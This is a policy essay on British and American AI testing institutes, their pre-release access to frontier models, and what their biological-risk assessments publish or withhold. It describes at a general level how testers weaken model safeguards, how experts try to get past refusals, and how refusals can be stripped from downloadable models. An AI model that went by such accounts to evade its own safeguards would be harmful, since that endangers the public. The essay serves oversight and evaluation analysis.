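Britain has no major AI developer, and its institute tests foreign companies' models by voluntary agreement. In May 2024, before the institute became a "security" body, a Commons committee expressed "major concern" that the institute could not get access to some developers' future models, Research Professional News reported.

Access later seemed to improve. In June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that the institute was one of a handful of organisations that had access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before their release, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). But Anthropic did not give the institute Mythos 5.1, which it launched on September 1. De Zoete told Byrne that Anthropic had given no organisation outside the United States access to that model. He also said his staff had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra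 before its release.

Later that month Politico reported that Cairncross's office had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with UK AISI until American authorities had tested them. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. A senior American official told Politico that the White House wanted to make sure US systems were secure first. He defended the request on the grounds that "they're American companies" and said the government had the same policy for every new frontier model (Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*). The policy could be consistent with Britain's earlier access, since American testers may have finished sooner with those models.

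UK AISI replied that it was still working closely with the American government and both companies. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* quotes a spokesperson as saying, "These risks do not stop at national borders." British officials had earlier told the Financial Times that Anthropic's decision on Mythos 5.1 was part of a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies.

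The White House was worried about hacking, but its request also affected testing for biological risk. If British testers cannot use a model before release, they cannot check whether it gives dangerous biological advice, and any problem that only they would have found would reach the public.

On October 12, Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, announced that the institute was testing the latest models. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* presented this as a reversal by Washington. In his speech, quoted in The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*, Narayan said Britain had worked for weeks with the US government and the companies "to retain access".

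It is less clear how much access Britain had lost or regained. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* noted that ministers had never confirmed a wider loss of access. Narayan named only one model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, while the White House's reported request had concerned OpenAI and Anthropic. He was confident the institute would be able to test the newest models, but said that a country using someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

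### Did the public work on biology change?

The published work of Britain's institute shows no retreat from biology, which is some evidence that it did not become a different kind of organisation. The institute made biological misuse a priority in 2023, kept it as one in 2025, and published general results on biology and chemistry ten months after changing its name. By then it had found that models could outperform researchers with doctorates on tests of scientific knowledge.

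The American institute's work on biology was also public under its old name. In July 2024 NIST released draft guidelines on preventing the misuse of powerful AI models, including for help with biological weapons. After the institute became CAISI, it published assessments for another year, including those of DeepSeek. It has released none of its own since June 2026, although its partner Scale AI has published the DualChem questions.

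The American reports therefore stopped because of a White House instruction, a year after the word "safety" was removed from the centre's name. Comparing publications is also a limited test, because an institute can keep issuing reports while putting less in each one, and the comparison leaves out secret results.

### A sharper focus or less public science?

Defenders of the new names can point to the institutes' small size. Ten million dollars does not pay for many tests, so it makes sense to spend it on harms that could kill large numbers of people. Measuring whether a model gives correct laboratory advice is also easier than settling a political argument about bias. Closer ties with defence scientists and intelligence agencies should give testers better information about threats.

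But both institutes already had most of those ties. Kyle described the work with defence scientists as under way, and the American task force was six months old when Lutnick made his announcement. The new names may have protected the work politically, particularly in Washington, where a new administration hostile to AI regulation might have closed a "safety" institute. Nobody can show what would have happened under the old names.

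Critics have better evidence of a loss of public science in the United States. The Wall Street Journal noted that CAISI, as a civilian agency, had been able to share its findings with the public and other researchers, and that analysts did not expect security agencies to do the same. Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, told the Associated Press that the administration was treating model safety as a national security matter that calls for secrecy. He thought this approach overshadowed risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights.

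The loss of independence is harder to judge. CAISI was always part of the Commerce Department, and UK AISI is part of the UK government, so cabinet secretaries or ministers could always have overruled them. The reported arrangement in Washington gives political officials a more direct way to do so.

### Why the two countries diverged

Britain and the United States learned in April 2026 that Mythos was unusually good at hacking. British ministers publicized their institute's results so that companies would improve their defences. But two months later, American officials stopped their centre's public reports and gave the NSA and other security bodies the main role in testing AI for hacking ability.

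One reason is that the most powerful models are American, so the US government can treat them as strategic assets and restrict who gets them. In June Lutnick imposed export controls on Anthropic, a year after criticizing the use of national security to justify regulation, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). Britain has no comparable models. Its influence depends on persuading companies to submit their models and other governments to trust its tests, which is easier if it publishes some of the results.

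Internal politics mattered too. Several offices in Washington competed to control testing, and CAISI had little funding and no lasting leader to defend it. Trump's advisers also distrusted Anthropic, one of the companies it worked with most closely. Britain's Labour government kept the institute and chair it had inherited from the Conservatives, and signed an agreement with Anthropic on the day it renamed the institute.

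## What do government assessments of AI and biology disclose, and what do they withhold?

British and American officials who test AI models for biological risk have published most about the least dangerous questions. The fullest American reports cover publicly available questions on ordinary laboratory research. For tests closer to misuse, officials have released a few overall results, usually without the questions and sometimes without the number of questions or people involved. Some of this withholding resembles older biodefense secrecy, but testers also depend on companies' goodwill, and a test question can stop being useful once it is public.

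### How a test runs

Companies usually give the testers a model that they have not yet released. They often remove or weaken some safeguards first, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Testers learn little about a model's abilities when it refuses to answer, and users may later find a way around the refusals. The two layers of safeguards are refusals that developers train into the model and separate filters that screen questions and answers. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) compared a Chinese model with American ones, and measured the American models' abilities with the filters off but the trained refusals still in place.

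US AISI and UK AISI (2024) described the next steps in their joint report on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Staff tried the test on a practice set of tasks, read the model's work and fixed any prompts or software that were holding it back. They then ran the full test and shared their initial findings with Anthropic before the model's release. They had limited time and spent far less than it would have cost to have people do the same tasks, so the scores may understate what a determined user could get from the model.

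UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, released in December 2025, lists several kinds of test. The simplest is a set of questions that a computer marks. In a longer task, the model might write a full laboratory procedure for a grader to score. An agent task has many steps. At each one, the model proposes an action, such as searching a database. Software carries out the action on a sealed-off computer, and the model sees the result before choosing its next action. Testers also ask experts to try to get past a model's safeguards.

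Uplift studies, which are trials with people, are the hardest tests to organize. Researchers give one group an AI model and another group only the internet, then compare how well the two groups do.

Every kind of test needs a baseline, a score to compare the result with. A model's score of 60 percent is impressive if specialists score 40 percent and unremarkable if they score 90. In an uplift study, the baseline is the score of the group without AI.

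### TRAINS and the May 2026 agreements

Results go to the developer and to officials. In the United States, other agencies can join a test or comment on it through the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which Commerce's institute has chaired since November 2024. According to NIST, members contribute experts and equipment, help develop new tests and assess risks jointly. A virologist from the National Institutes of Health and a weapons specialist from an Energy Department laboratory could therefore examine the same model.

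NIST presented the task force as a way to carry out Biden's national security memorandum on AI, which Trump cancelled in June 2026. NIST's public description of the task force dates from a month before the cancellation, so it is unclear whether its work has changed.

On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Together with earlier deals with Anthropic and OpenAI, these gave the government early access to models from five major developers (The Decoder, *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*).

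NIST says the new agreements "support testing in classified environments", but does not promise that such tests will happen. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* went further, reporting that the models "will be tested" in those environments. NIST's announcement does not mention biology.

NIST also said that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that companies had still not released. The centre's detailed public reports appear to cover only a small share of these evaluations.

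### The joint reports of 2024

In late 2024, the US and UK AI Safety Institutes published two joint reports, one on Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November and one on OpenAI's o1 in December. The American half of each report describes its biology tests in nearly as much detail as a scientific paper would. The US institute used LAB-Bench, a public set of multiple-choice questions that test practical research skills, such as reading a data table or finding the error in a lab protocol. It chose five of the eight sections, 1,166 questions in all, and compared the models with experts who had PhD-level training.

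The American testers charted the scores with error bars of one standard error, which shows roughly how much a score might change with a different sample of questions. If a model got half the questions right, the standard error would be about nine percentage points on the smallest section, which had 33 questions, and about two on the largest, which had 600.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet did much worse than the experts on three sections, about as well on one, and slightly better on questions about DNA and protein sequences, for which it had software tools. o1 matched the experts on the 33-question section only when testers asked it each question 20 times and took its most common answer.

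US AISI and UK AISI (2024) also checked whether the multiple-choice format had inflated the scores of o1 and other models. The American testers rewrote five groups of 40 questions so that the model had to supply its own answer, and scores generally fell. Some of o1's wrong answers were nearly right, such as 380 when the answer key gave 379. The report includes this example, so biologists can judge whether an error of one would matter in a laboratory.

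The American half could be this open because the questions were already public and had nothing to do with weapons. Using such questions also limits what the tests can show about danger. The testers wrote that they remained "uncertain" how o1's abilities in biology might translate into real-world risks.

UK AISI ran its own biology tests on both models. In each report, it said it was "not publishing its findings in this domain at this time" and gave no reason. It disclosed much more about hacking, including results from private tests. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it described 47 hacking challenges, 32 of them private, gave examples, and reported that the model solved 90 percent of the easiest group within ten attempts.

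### CAISI's reports on Chinese models

The later American reports are mostly about Chinese models and contain little on biological risk. In September 2025 CAISI compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, some of them private and built with universities and other federal agencies. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* lists findings on performance, cost, security, political bias and popularity, but none on biological misuse. CAISI's later evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from another Chinese developer, covered hacking, software, science and mathematics.

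CAISI (2026) published scores for DeepSeek V4 Pro on 1 May. Biology appears only as part of two general science tests, on which the model scored 90 and 74 percent. The best American model in the comparison scored 96 and 79. The tests consist mostly of exam-style questions and also cover physics and chemistry, so the scores are poor evidence of whether a model could help someone misuse a microbe.

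The assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, comes closer to testing for misuse. CAISI asked several models a private set of "select sensitive biological queries". GLM-5.2 answered them less often than the other Chinese models, but much more often and in more detail than the American ones. CAISI charted the results but did not disclose how many questions it asked or what subjects they covered. For the matching test on hacking, it disclosed that there were 30 requests and gave their general subjects.

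CAISI scored the biology answers for "compliance and detail, not accuracy", so a detailed but wrong answer could score as high as a correct one. The test can therefore measure how readily a model answers, but not whether its advice would work. To score accuracy, CAISI would have needed an answer key for dangerous questions and biologists qualified to write it. Refusals also provide less protection in a model like GLM-5.2, because anyone can download it and remove them, as CAISI warned.

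The GLM-5.2 assessment is dated July 8, 2026, about a month after White House officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which covers a Chinese model released on July 16, also came after that instruction. The halt therefore had at least two exceptions, although the Associated Press reported in November that publication had not resumed. Both exceptions concern Chinese models, which suggests that officials may have been more worried about disclosures on American ones.

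### What Britain has published since

UK AISI's trends report describes a private set of more than 280 open-ended biology questions. The expert baseline was 38 percent. Models scored roughly 23 percent in 2022, and by 2025 the best models scored up to 60 percent higher than the baseline, or about 61 percent.

The experts had doctorates or were "equivalent professionals", such as someone with at least four years in biosecurity policy. Such a person may know less about laboratory technique than a working virologist, so the mix of experts affects how impressive the comparison is. UK AISI says it made the questions difficult on purpose, but an outside biologist who cannot read them has no way to tell whether the experts scored 38 percent because the questions were hard or because some were badly written.

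UK AISI also ran a trial in which people without expertise wrote instructions for recreating a virus in the laboratory. The odds of writing feasible instructions were 4.7 times as high for those who used AI models as for those who used only the internet, with a confidence interval of 2.8 to 7.9. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* described success as "almost five times more likely", but odds are not the same as likelihood. If 2 percent of the internet group succeeded, about 9 percent of the AI group would have. If 50 percent of the internet group succeeded, about 82 percent of the AI group would have, which is less than twice the internet group's rate.

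UK AISI gave the ratio but not either group's success rate, so readers cannot tell which of these it found. It also did not give the number of participants with the result. If it used a standard calculation, the width of the interval suggests that it scored a few hundred sets of instructions.

The institute has also studied novices working in wet labs, where people handle real biological or chemical material, and says it aims to publish more of the results. According to Transformer, it reported that "novices can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" with access to AI.

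Governments do not keep all trials with human participants secret. For example, UK AISI funded a trial of AI and hacking that ran from September 2025 to January 2026, and RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes the trial's design and 157 participants.

### An open trial of novices

A group outside government has published a laboratory trial in biology that includes nearly all the information missing from the British account. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to have access to the internet and AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to have access to the internet only. The AI models ran without safety filters.

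Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together simulated making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received goals and a stocked laboratory, but no instructions. The researchers had registered in advance the main outcome they would measure, and the people who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

The main outcome was whether participants completed the three central tasks. Four people in the AI group did (5.2 percent), as did five in the internet group (6.6 percent), a difference that could easily be chance (P = 0.759). But too few people finished to rule out an effect of AI. The AI group's true success rate could have been anywhere from about a quarter to 2.6 times that of the internet group.

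Other results suggested a modest benefit. In the AI group, 69 percent grew cells to the required standard, compared with 55 percent in the internet group, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The researchers also tracked 22 steps, and more of the AI group than of the internet group reached 21 of them. When the researchers pooled all the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

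The researchers also found that the AI models often suggested incorrect DNA sequences and materials. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. During the trial, people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while people who had it became less convinced. Active Site, which ran the trial, wrote in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that the result surprised many experts, who had expected a larger effect.

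The table compares what each assessment disclosed about biology.

| Assessment | Tasks | Baseline | Sample size | Result | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, late 2024: US tests | Public | PhD-level experts | 1,166 questions | Charted for five sections | Error bars |
| The same models: UK tests | Withheld | Withheld | Withheld | Withheld | Withheld |
| Three DeepSeek models, September 2025 | No biological-risk test in the summary | None | None | None | None |
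| DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026 | General science tests | Other models | Not given | 90% and 74% | Given only for the overall score across all subjects |
| GLM-5.2, July 2026 | Private; subjects withheld | Other models | Not given | Charted | Spread shown for level of detail only |
| UK question set, December 2025 | Private; described in general terms | Experts, 38% | Over 280 questions | Up to 60% above experts | Error bars |
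| UK writing trial, December 2025 | Described briefly | Internet group; success rate not given | Not given with the result | 4.7 times the odds | 2.8 to 7.9 |
| Trial of novices, February 2026 | Described in detail | Internet group, 6.6% | 153 people | AI group, 5.2% | Ratio of 0.24 to 2.62 |

Britain found a large effect and Hong and colleagues found a small one. Both may be right, because writing instructions is easier than carrying them out. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, by Zhang, Knight and colleagues, tested novices only on computers and also found a large effect, with those who had AI about four times as accurate as those who didn't. The difference between written and practical work fits Kathleen Vogel's argument about tacit knowledge.

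The British statement that novices "can succeed" in the laboratory is harder to weigh. In the open trial, more than half of the internet group grew cells without AI, so a success rate for people with AI means little unless readers also know the rate without it. UK AISI may well have that figure, but without seeing it, readers cannot tell whether the two accounts conflict.

Hong and colleagues tested models from mid-2025 in their open trial. Companies have since released much more capable ones, so the result is weak evidence about the models of late 2026. Because the design is public, another team could repeat the trial with newer models.

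Government laboratories can be open about routine exercises. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Employees with no laboratory experience tried to make common bacteria produce a test molecule, some with an AI model and some with only the internet.

### Which older habits recur

The institutes share results much as agencies share information under need-to-know. The developer gets the details it needs to fix its model and officials get those they need to make policy, while everyone else gets a summary or nothing. An institute can withhold a result without classifying it. It then does not have to set a date for the secrecy to end or answer challenges to a classification marking, although in the United States outsiders can still request the records.

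Some of CAISI's wording resembles an intelligence estimate. It judged that GLM-5.2 was "probably" the most capable model of its kind when it was released, but didn't say what odds it meant. CAISI's staff may have been using the word in its everyday sense, and the vagueness matters little here because readers can check the judgment against the published scores. It would matter more in a biology assessment that gave only the conclusion.

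Withholding the baseline success rate is a more serious problem. Without it, a minister who reads that AI multiplies the odds of success by 4.7 cannot tell whether success is still rare or most people can now do the task. Colin Powell had a similar difficulty in 2003, when he did not know how much of the case about Iraq's mobile laboratories depended on one informant.

Because the questions are private, most biologists also cannot check the tests, even those with clearances. The exclusion is not complete, since the experts who set UK AISI's baseline had to answer its questions and the TRAINS members include the National Institutes of Health. But these people work with the testers, and an outsider with no stake in the result might be quicker to point out a flawed question.

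### Limits that come from elsewhere

The institutes withhold some information for reasons that have little to do with national security. UK AISI and CAISI both depend on companies to share their models voluntarily, which gives them a reason not to embarrass those companies. UK AISI says its trends report is not meant to compare particular models or developers. CAISI did not need the cooperation of DeepSeek or Z.ai, because it could download their models and run them on its own servers. Company confidentiality does not rule out publication, however. In 2024 the institutes named Anthropic's and OpenAI's models and published their scores.

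Testers also keep some questions private so that models cannot learn them in advance, which was one reason US AISI and UK AISI gave for using private hacking challenges. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading American models on CAISI's tests, some of them private, though it looked only about two months behind on the tests that DeepSeek chose to report. Prior exposure to the questions could explain the gap, but DeepSeek may also have picked tests that suited its model.

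The best reason for secrecy in biology is that some questions and results are dangerous to reveal, and UK AISI says it withholds the details of high-risk tasks to prevent misuse. But officials have not applied that reasoning consistently. In the GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI named the models that answered sensitive biology questions most readily, which might help an attacker, but left out how many questions it had asked. The number of people who took part in the British writing trial, and the number who succeeded without AI, are also undisclosed. None of these numbers would help an attacker, and scientists need them to judge how much the results mean.

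## How can secret findings be shared with people who lack clearances?

Officials can share a secret finding with people who lack clearances by rewriting it without the sensitive details, by moving those details to a classified annex, or by letting a few outsiders see the evidence and report on it. People who cannot see the withheld material have to trust someone else's account of it. The methods differ mainly in who decides what outsiders see and how much of it they can check.

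### Tearlines

A tearline is a version of an intelligence report that leaves out how the agency got the information, so that more people can read it. The name comes from printed reports in which a line separated the releasable text from the rest. ODNI's 2012 directive *Tearline Production and Dissemination* sets the rules.

The facts and judgments in a tearline must match the original report. The agency that wrote the report controls the wording, but an agency requesting a tearline may suggest text. The originating agency generally has seven days to answer a routine request and 24 hours to answer an urgent one about an imminent threat. If it refuses, it must give a reason, and the requester can appeal to its head. The Director of National Intelligence settles disputes that the agencies cannot resolve themselves.

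In the earlier feed mill example, the epidemiologist did not know about an informant's compartmented report. A tearline could have helped her. It might have read, "A foreign group has discussed contaminating animal feed. The credibility of the source is undetermined." She could then have asked a laboratory to look for deliberate contamination, though she could not have found out how the informant knew or whether he had been right before.

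But she might not get those two sentences under the directive. Agencies must attach an unclassified tearline to any unevaluated threat report that identifies a specific American target, place or method of attack. But they may leave compartmented information out of tearlines, and the informant's report was in a compartment. The directive requires the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to send tearlines on weapons of mass destruction to state and local police and "other emergency responders". It does not mention health departments.

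Agencies must also rate the source in tearlines about domestic threats. "Undetermined" means the agency knows too little to judge the source, and "potentially credible" means it has some basis for believing the source. ODNI requires agencies to tell recipients when their view of a source changes. That rule addresses one of the failures before the Iraq war, when a known fabricator's report stayed in use. It might have helped less with Curveball, because agencies may leave out information from sensitive foreign partners, and National Intelligence Estimates do not have to come with tearlines.

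ODNI's *Intelligence Community Directives* still listed the directive in April 2026. The directive does not require agencies to publish how many requests they refuse or how often they miss the deadlines, so outsiders cannot tell how well it works.

### Classified annexes

An agency can publish a report and put the sensitive evidence in an annex for cleared readers. Senators suggested this format in August 2026 when they asked for the White House's rules on AI testing. The agency usually decides what goes in the annex. Readers without clearances know that something is missing, but they can't tell whether it would change their view of the public part.

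People who read only the public summary of the intelligence agencies' 2021 review of the origin of COVID-19 could not weigh some of the evidence for themselves. The CIA officer James Erdman described one document from the annex to the classified version in testimony that two Republican senators sent to the CIA's director (Paul and Johnson, 2026). In that document, from May 2020, an Energy Department laboratory reported that all the conditions for a leak were present at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. According to Erdman, agencies circulated the report widely but left it out of their 2020 assessments. The report showed at most that a leak was possible, and other Energy Department papers supported a natural origin.

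In 2023 Congress ordered ODNI to declassify information on possible links between the institute and the pandemic. Erdman testified that he later saw thousands of pages that he believed the law covered and the agencies had ignored. He is only one witness, and he is openly hostile to how the agencies handled the subject. But whether or not he is right, such a law depends on the agencies to identify the documents it covers.

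Congressional staff have adapted the format for interviews. On April 10, 2026, they questioned Ralph Baric, a coronavirus researcher at the University of North Carolina who had advised the intelligence agencies. The morning session was unclassified. If an answer required classified information, or if he was unsure whether it did, Baric was to say so for the record, and staff would ask again that afternoon in a secure room. The Senate Homeland Security Committee's *Transcribed Interview of Dr. Ralph Baric* (2026) opens with findings chosen by the chairman, Senator Rand Paul, but readers can check them against the morning's transcript. The transcript also shows which questions Baric deferred, a detail that a rewritten summary might omit.

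### Cleared panels of scientists

Baric belonged to the Biological Sciences Experts Group, the panel of outside scientists that ODNI created in 2006. According to *Experts Advise IC on Classified Biosecurity Activities* (Aftergood, 2010), the original plan was for 12 members, supported by a larger network of specialists. ODNI's National Counterproliferation Center ran the group, and representatives of the intelligence agencies sat on its steering committee. The plan barred members from collecting intelligence or writing finished assessments.

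The agencies gained specialists they did not have on staff, who could examine secret evidence directly and catch technical mistakes. But a member of the group who finds a secret experiment sound usually cannot tell colleagues why, or even that the experiment exists, so other scientists have only the member's reputation to go on. Members also do not have to reveal that they belong. FAS (2010) reported that in August 2010 ODNI told a records requester it could not disclose any fact about what the group had done.

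This secrecy also makes conflicts of interest hard to see. According to a letter from the Senate Homeland Security Committee (2025), Baric sent out slides on the new coronavirus in late January 2020, including one that discussed an accidental release from the Wuhan institute. Baric had collaborated with a leading scientist there. Erdman testified that after talking with intelligence officials, Baric gave them a new version without the discussion of a leak. Erdman did not say who had suggested the change or why. Other virologists could not ask about it at the time because they did not know about the slides.

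Paul, who chairs the Senate Homeland Security Committee, argued that outside advice is of little use unless the advisers are independent. Erdman went further, alleging that officials had waived normal counterintelligence checks on members and that the group's work had grown to include drafting papers and doing laboratory research on sensitive weapons topics. But he agreed that the government needs such scientists. The people who know most about a rare virus have often worked with the laboratories under suspicion, so excluding them all would leave the panel less able to judge the evidence. ODNI could instead publish members' names, funding and recusals. Publication might expose some members to foreign spies, but it would reveal little about what they had seen.

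Panels do not have to be this secret. Anyone can now read reports on interrogation and on how analysts work in teams from the Intelligence Science Board, another group that advised the agencies (FAS, *Intelligence Science Board*). It is unclear who will manage the biology group in the future. ODNI's counterproliferation center, which had since added biosecurity to its name, was in its last weeks in April 2026 as the agencies reorganized their work on biological threats, according to Intelligence Online's *Comment le renseignement américain s'attaque au défi des biotechnologies* (2026).

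### One-time briefings

An agency can also read in an outsider on a single matter, without giving them lasting access to anything else. The agency chooses the outsider and the evidence they see, and the outsider promises to keep it secret. This is faster than setting up a panel, but it gives the outsider little chance to test what officials say.

The biosecurity board that reviewed the H5N1 bird flu papers in 2012 received a classified briefing, but its members could not see the evidence behind it. Officials could have let one or two members with the right clearance read the evidence and tell the others whether the briefing described it fairly.

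After a briefing, the feed mill epidemiologist could order the right tests but could not explain them to her own team. She might also have to submit a later paper on the outbreak for government review. The two-sentence tearline would probably be more useful to her than a briefing.

### The Academies and the anthrax letters

In 2008 the FBI asked the National Research Council to review the science in its investigation of the 2001 anthrax letters. Most of the evidence was restricted as law enforcement material rather than for intelligence reasons, but the committee faced many of the same obstacles. Under its charge, the committee could judge whether the FBI's methods were reliable and its scientific conclusions appropriate, but could not give an opinion on who was guilty.

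According to the National Research Council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011), the FBI first sent the review committee about 9,000 pages, with no written explanation of why its scientists had run each test. The FBI had collected 1,070 anthrax samples from 20 laboratories, and the documents often used different code numbers for the same set of samples. Some passages were blacked out, and much of the information was compartmentalized. The FBI always responded to the committee's questions, but some answers were terse. It deflected other questions as intruding on the criminal investigation, even when the committee explained that they were scientific.

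The Justice Department closed the case in February 2010, after the committee's fourth meeting. That December, the FBI supplied another 641 pages, including laboratory notebooks and reports of scientific review meetings. The committee held a final briefing with officials in January 2011 and published its report the next month.

The committee still faulted the FBI for overstating the science (KUNC's *FBI Faulted for Overstating Science in Anthrax Case* (2011)). It concluded that the science alone could not establish where the anthrax came from, according to the Academies' press release, *Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings*. But it agreed that the FBI had identified the strain correctly and that there was no evidence that silicon had been added to make the powder spread better.

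Two arrangements made these conclusions more trustworthy than those of a secret panel. The National Academies appointed unpaid committee members who had to meet conflict-of-interest standards and sent the report to outside reviewers. The FBI's contract also required the committee's documents to go into a public file when the report came out, so other scientists could check how the committee had interpreted them.

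Readers still could not check everything, because the committee reported on samples from an overseas site without naming it. The FBI and intelligence agencies had taken the samples there because they suspected a terrorist group of producing anthrax at the site. No anthrax grew from the samples, but genetic tests gave inconsistent signs of the strain used in the letters. The committee also could not be sure whether the FBI held other relevant records. A complete index of the scientific files, delivered at the start, would have let the committee ask for the notebooks much earlier.

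### Tiered access

With tiered access, the owner of sensitive material gives the full version to a few people, a partial version to others and a summary to the public. The 2011 proposal to share the full H5N1 methods only with people who needed them would have worked this way. It failed partly because nobody could agree who should choose the recipients. A company that owns its test results can decide for itself who receives them.

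Anthropic redacts its safety reports and shares the full text with selected reviewers. In a 2026 report on its model Claude Opus 4.6, the company said it had removed text that would directly help someone misuse the model, and some commercially sensitive text. Its technical staff and an internal team could read the removed passages, and it promised to share them with some outside reviewers. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*, SecureBio, a biosecurity group, reviewed the unredacted chemical and biological section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and called its review the first of its kind.

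Reviewers with this access can disagree in public. METR, a non-profit group that tests AI models, saw unpublished material on whether Anthropic's models could dangerously automate research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the company had not adequately supported its claim of very low risk. Readers cannot repeat METR's analysis, but they can see that it was willing to criticize the company. However, the company still chooses who gets access, which gives reviewers who want it again a reason to soften their criticism.

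*Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, posted later on the online forum LessWrong, called for outside assessments like SecureBio's at every major release, more tests run by people, and new biological tests developed with outside groups. It agreed with Anthropic that the model probably did not cross the company's threshold for its most serious chemical and biological risks, but warned that the same level of testing would probably be too shallow for more powerful models.

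### A public summary in outline

Government testers could combine tiered access with a fuller public summary. The table sketches one for an invented trial of whether an AI model helps novices plan a difficult laboratory procedure.

| Part | What the public would read |
|---|---|
| Design | The testers randomly gave volunteers either the model and the internet or the internet alone. Graders did not know who had used the model. |
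| Sample size | 240 people without laboratory training, 120 in each group |
| Baseline | 18 people with only the internet wrote a workable plan (15%). |
| Result | 36 people with the model did so (30%). |
| Uncertainty | The difference is 15 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 5 to 25. |
| Judgment | The model very likely helps novices write such plans. |
| Confidence | Moderate. The trial was well controlled, but nobody has repeated it or tried the plans in a laboratory. |
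| Withheld | The procedure, the questions, the scoring guide and the plans |
| Outside check | Three named biologists with no ties to the testers or the developer read everything. One disputed two scoring rules, but dropping them did not change the result. |

With this layout, a minister could see that most novices still failed, which an odds ratio alone would not show. Judgment and confidence are in separate rows, as the intelligence agencies' rules require. The National Research Council's *Intelligence Analysis for Tomorrow* (2011) urged the agencies to develop standard ways of expressing confidence and to test them. Testers could try this layout on readers before adopting it.

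The public would still have to trust the three biologists about whether the procedure resembled a real step toward a weapon. If the model was already on sale, the testers might also need to delay the summary until the developer had improved its safeguards.

Anthropic has published an account of this kind about a different problem. It had left its biological filters off for contractors' conversations with its models, and it used another model to search those conversations for harmful biology. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the search flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. All but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate attempts to test the models' safeguards. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic published its method and counts but not the dangerous passages. Outsiders cannot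 tell how many harmful conversations the search missed.

### When harmless facts add up

Security officials object that several harmless disclosures can reveal a secret when combined, an argument often called the mosaic theory. Obama's order on classification reflects a version of this theory. It allows officials to classify a collection of unclassified facts if together they reveal something sensitive that they do not reveal separately.

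Separately published scores can reveal a sensitive result through simple subtraction. Suppose testers report that a model answered 60 percent of 240 biology questions correctly, or 144. Months later, another team reports that the same model answered 65 percent of the 200 harmless ones of those questions correctly, or 130. The model therefore got 14 of the 40 sensitive questions right. If the teams publish both figures for ten models, an attacker can work out which one did best on the sensitive questions. Each team might have cleared its own report without noticing this.

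But almost any fact might reveal a secret when combined with some other fact, and an outsider cannot disprove a danger that officials will not describe. Officials who raise this objection should therefore have to tell a cleared reviewer which secret is at risk and which facts would reveal it. They could do so in the subtraction example. They probably could not for the number of volunteers or the baseline in the invented trial, because neither contains information about the procedure. They might be able to for the results of each stage of the procedure, since those could show where novices struggle most.

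Testers can prevent most of the subtraction by deciding in advance which totals to publish and refusing to break down the same questions differently later. Researchers would lose some detail but keep the figures they need to judge the size of the effect.
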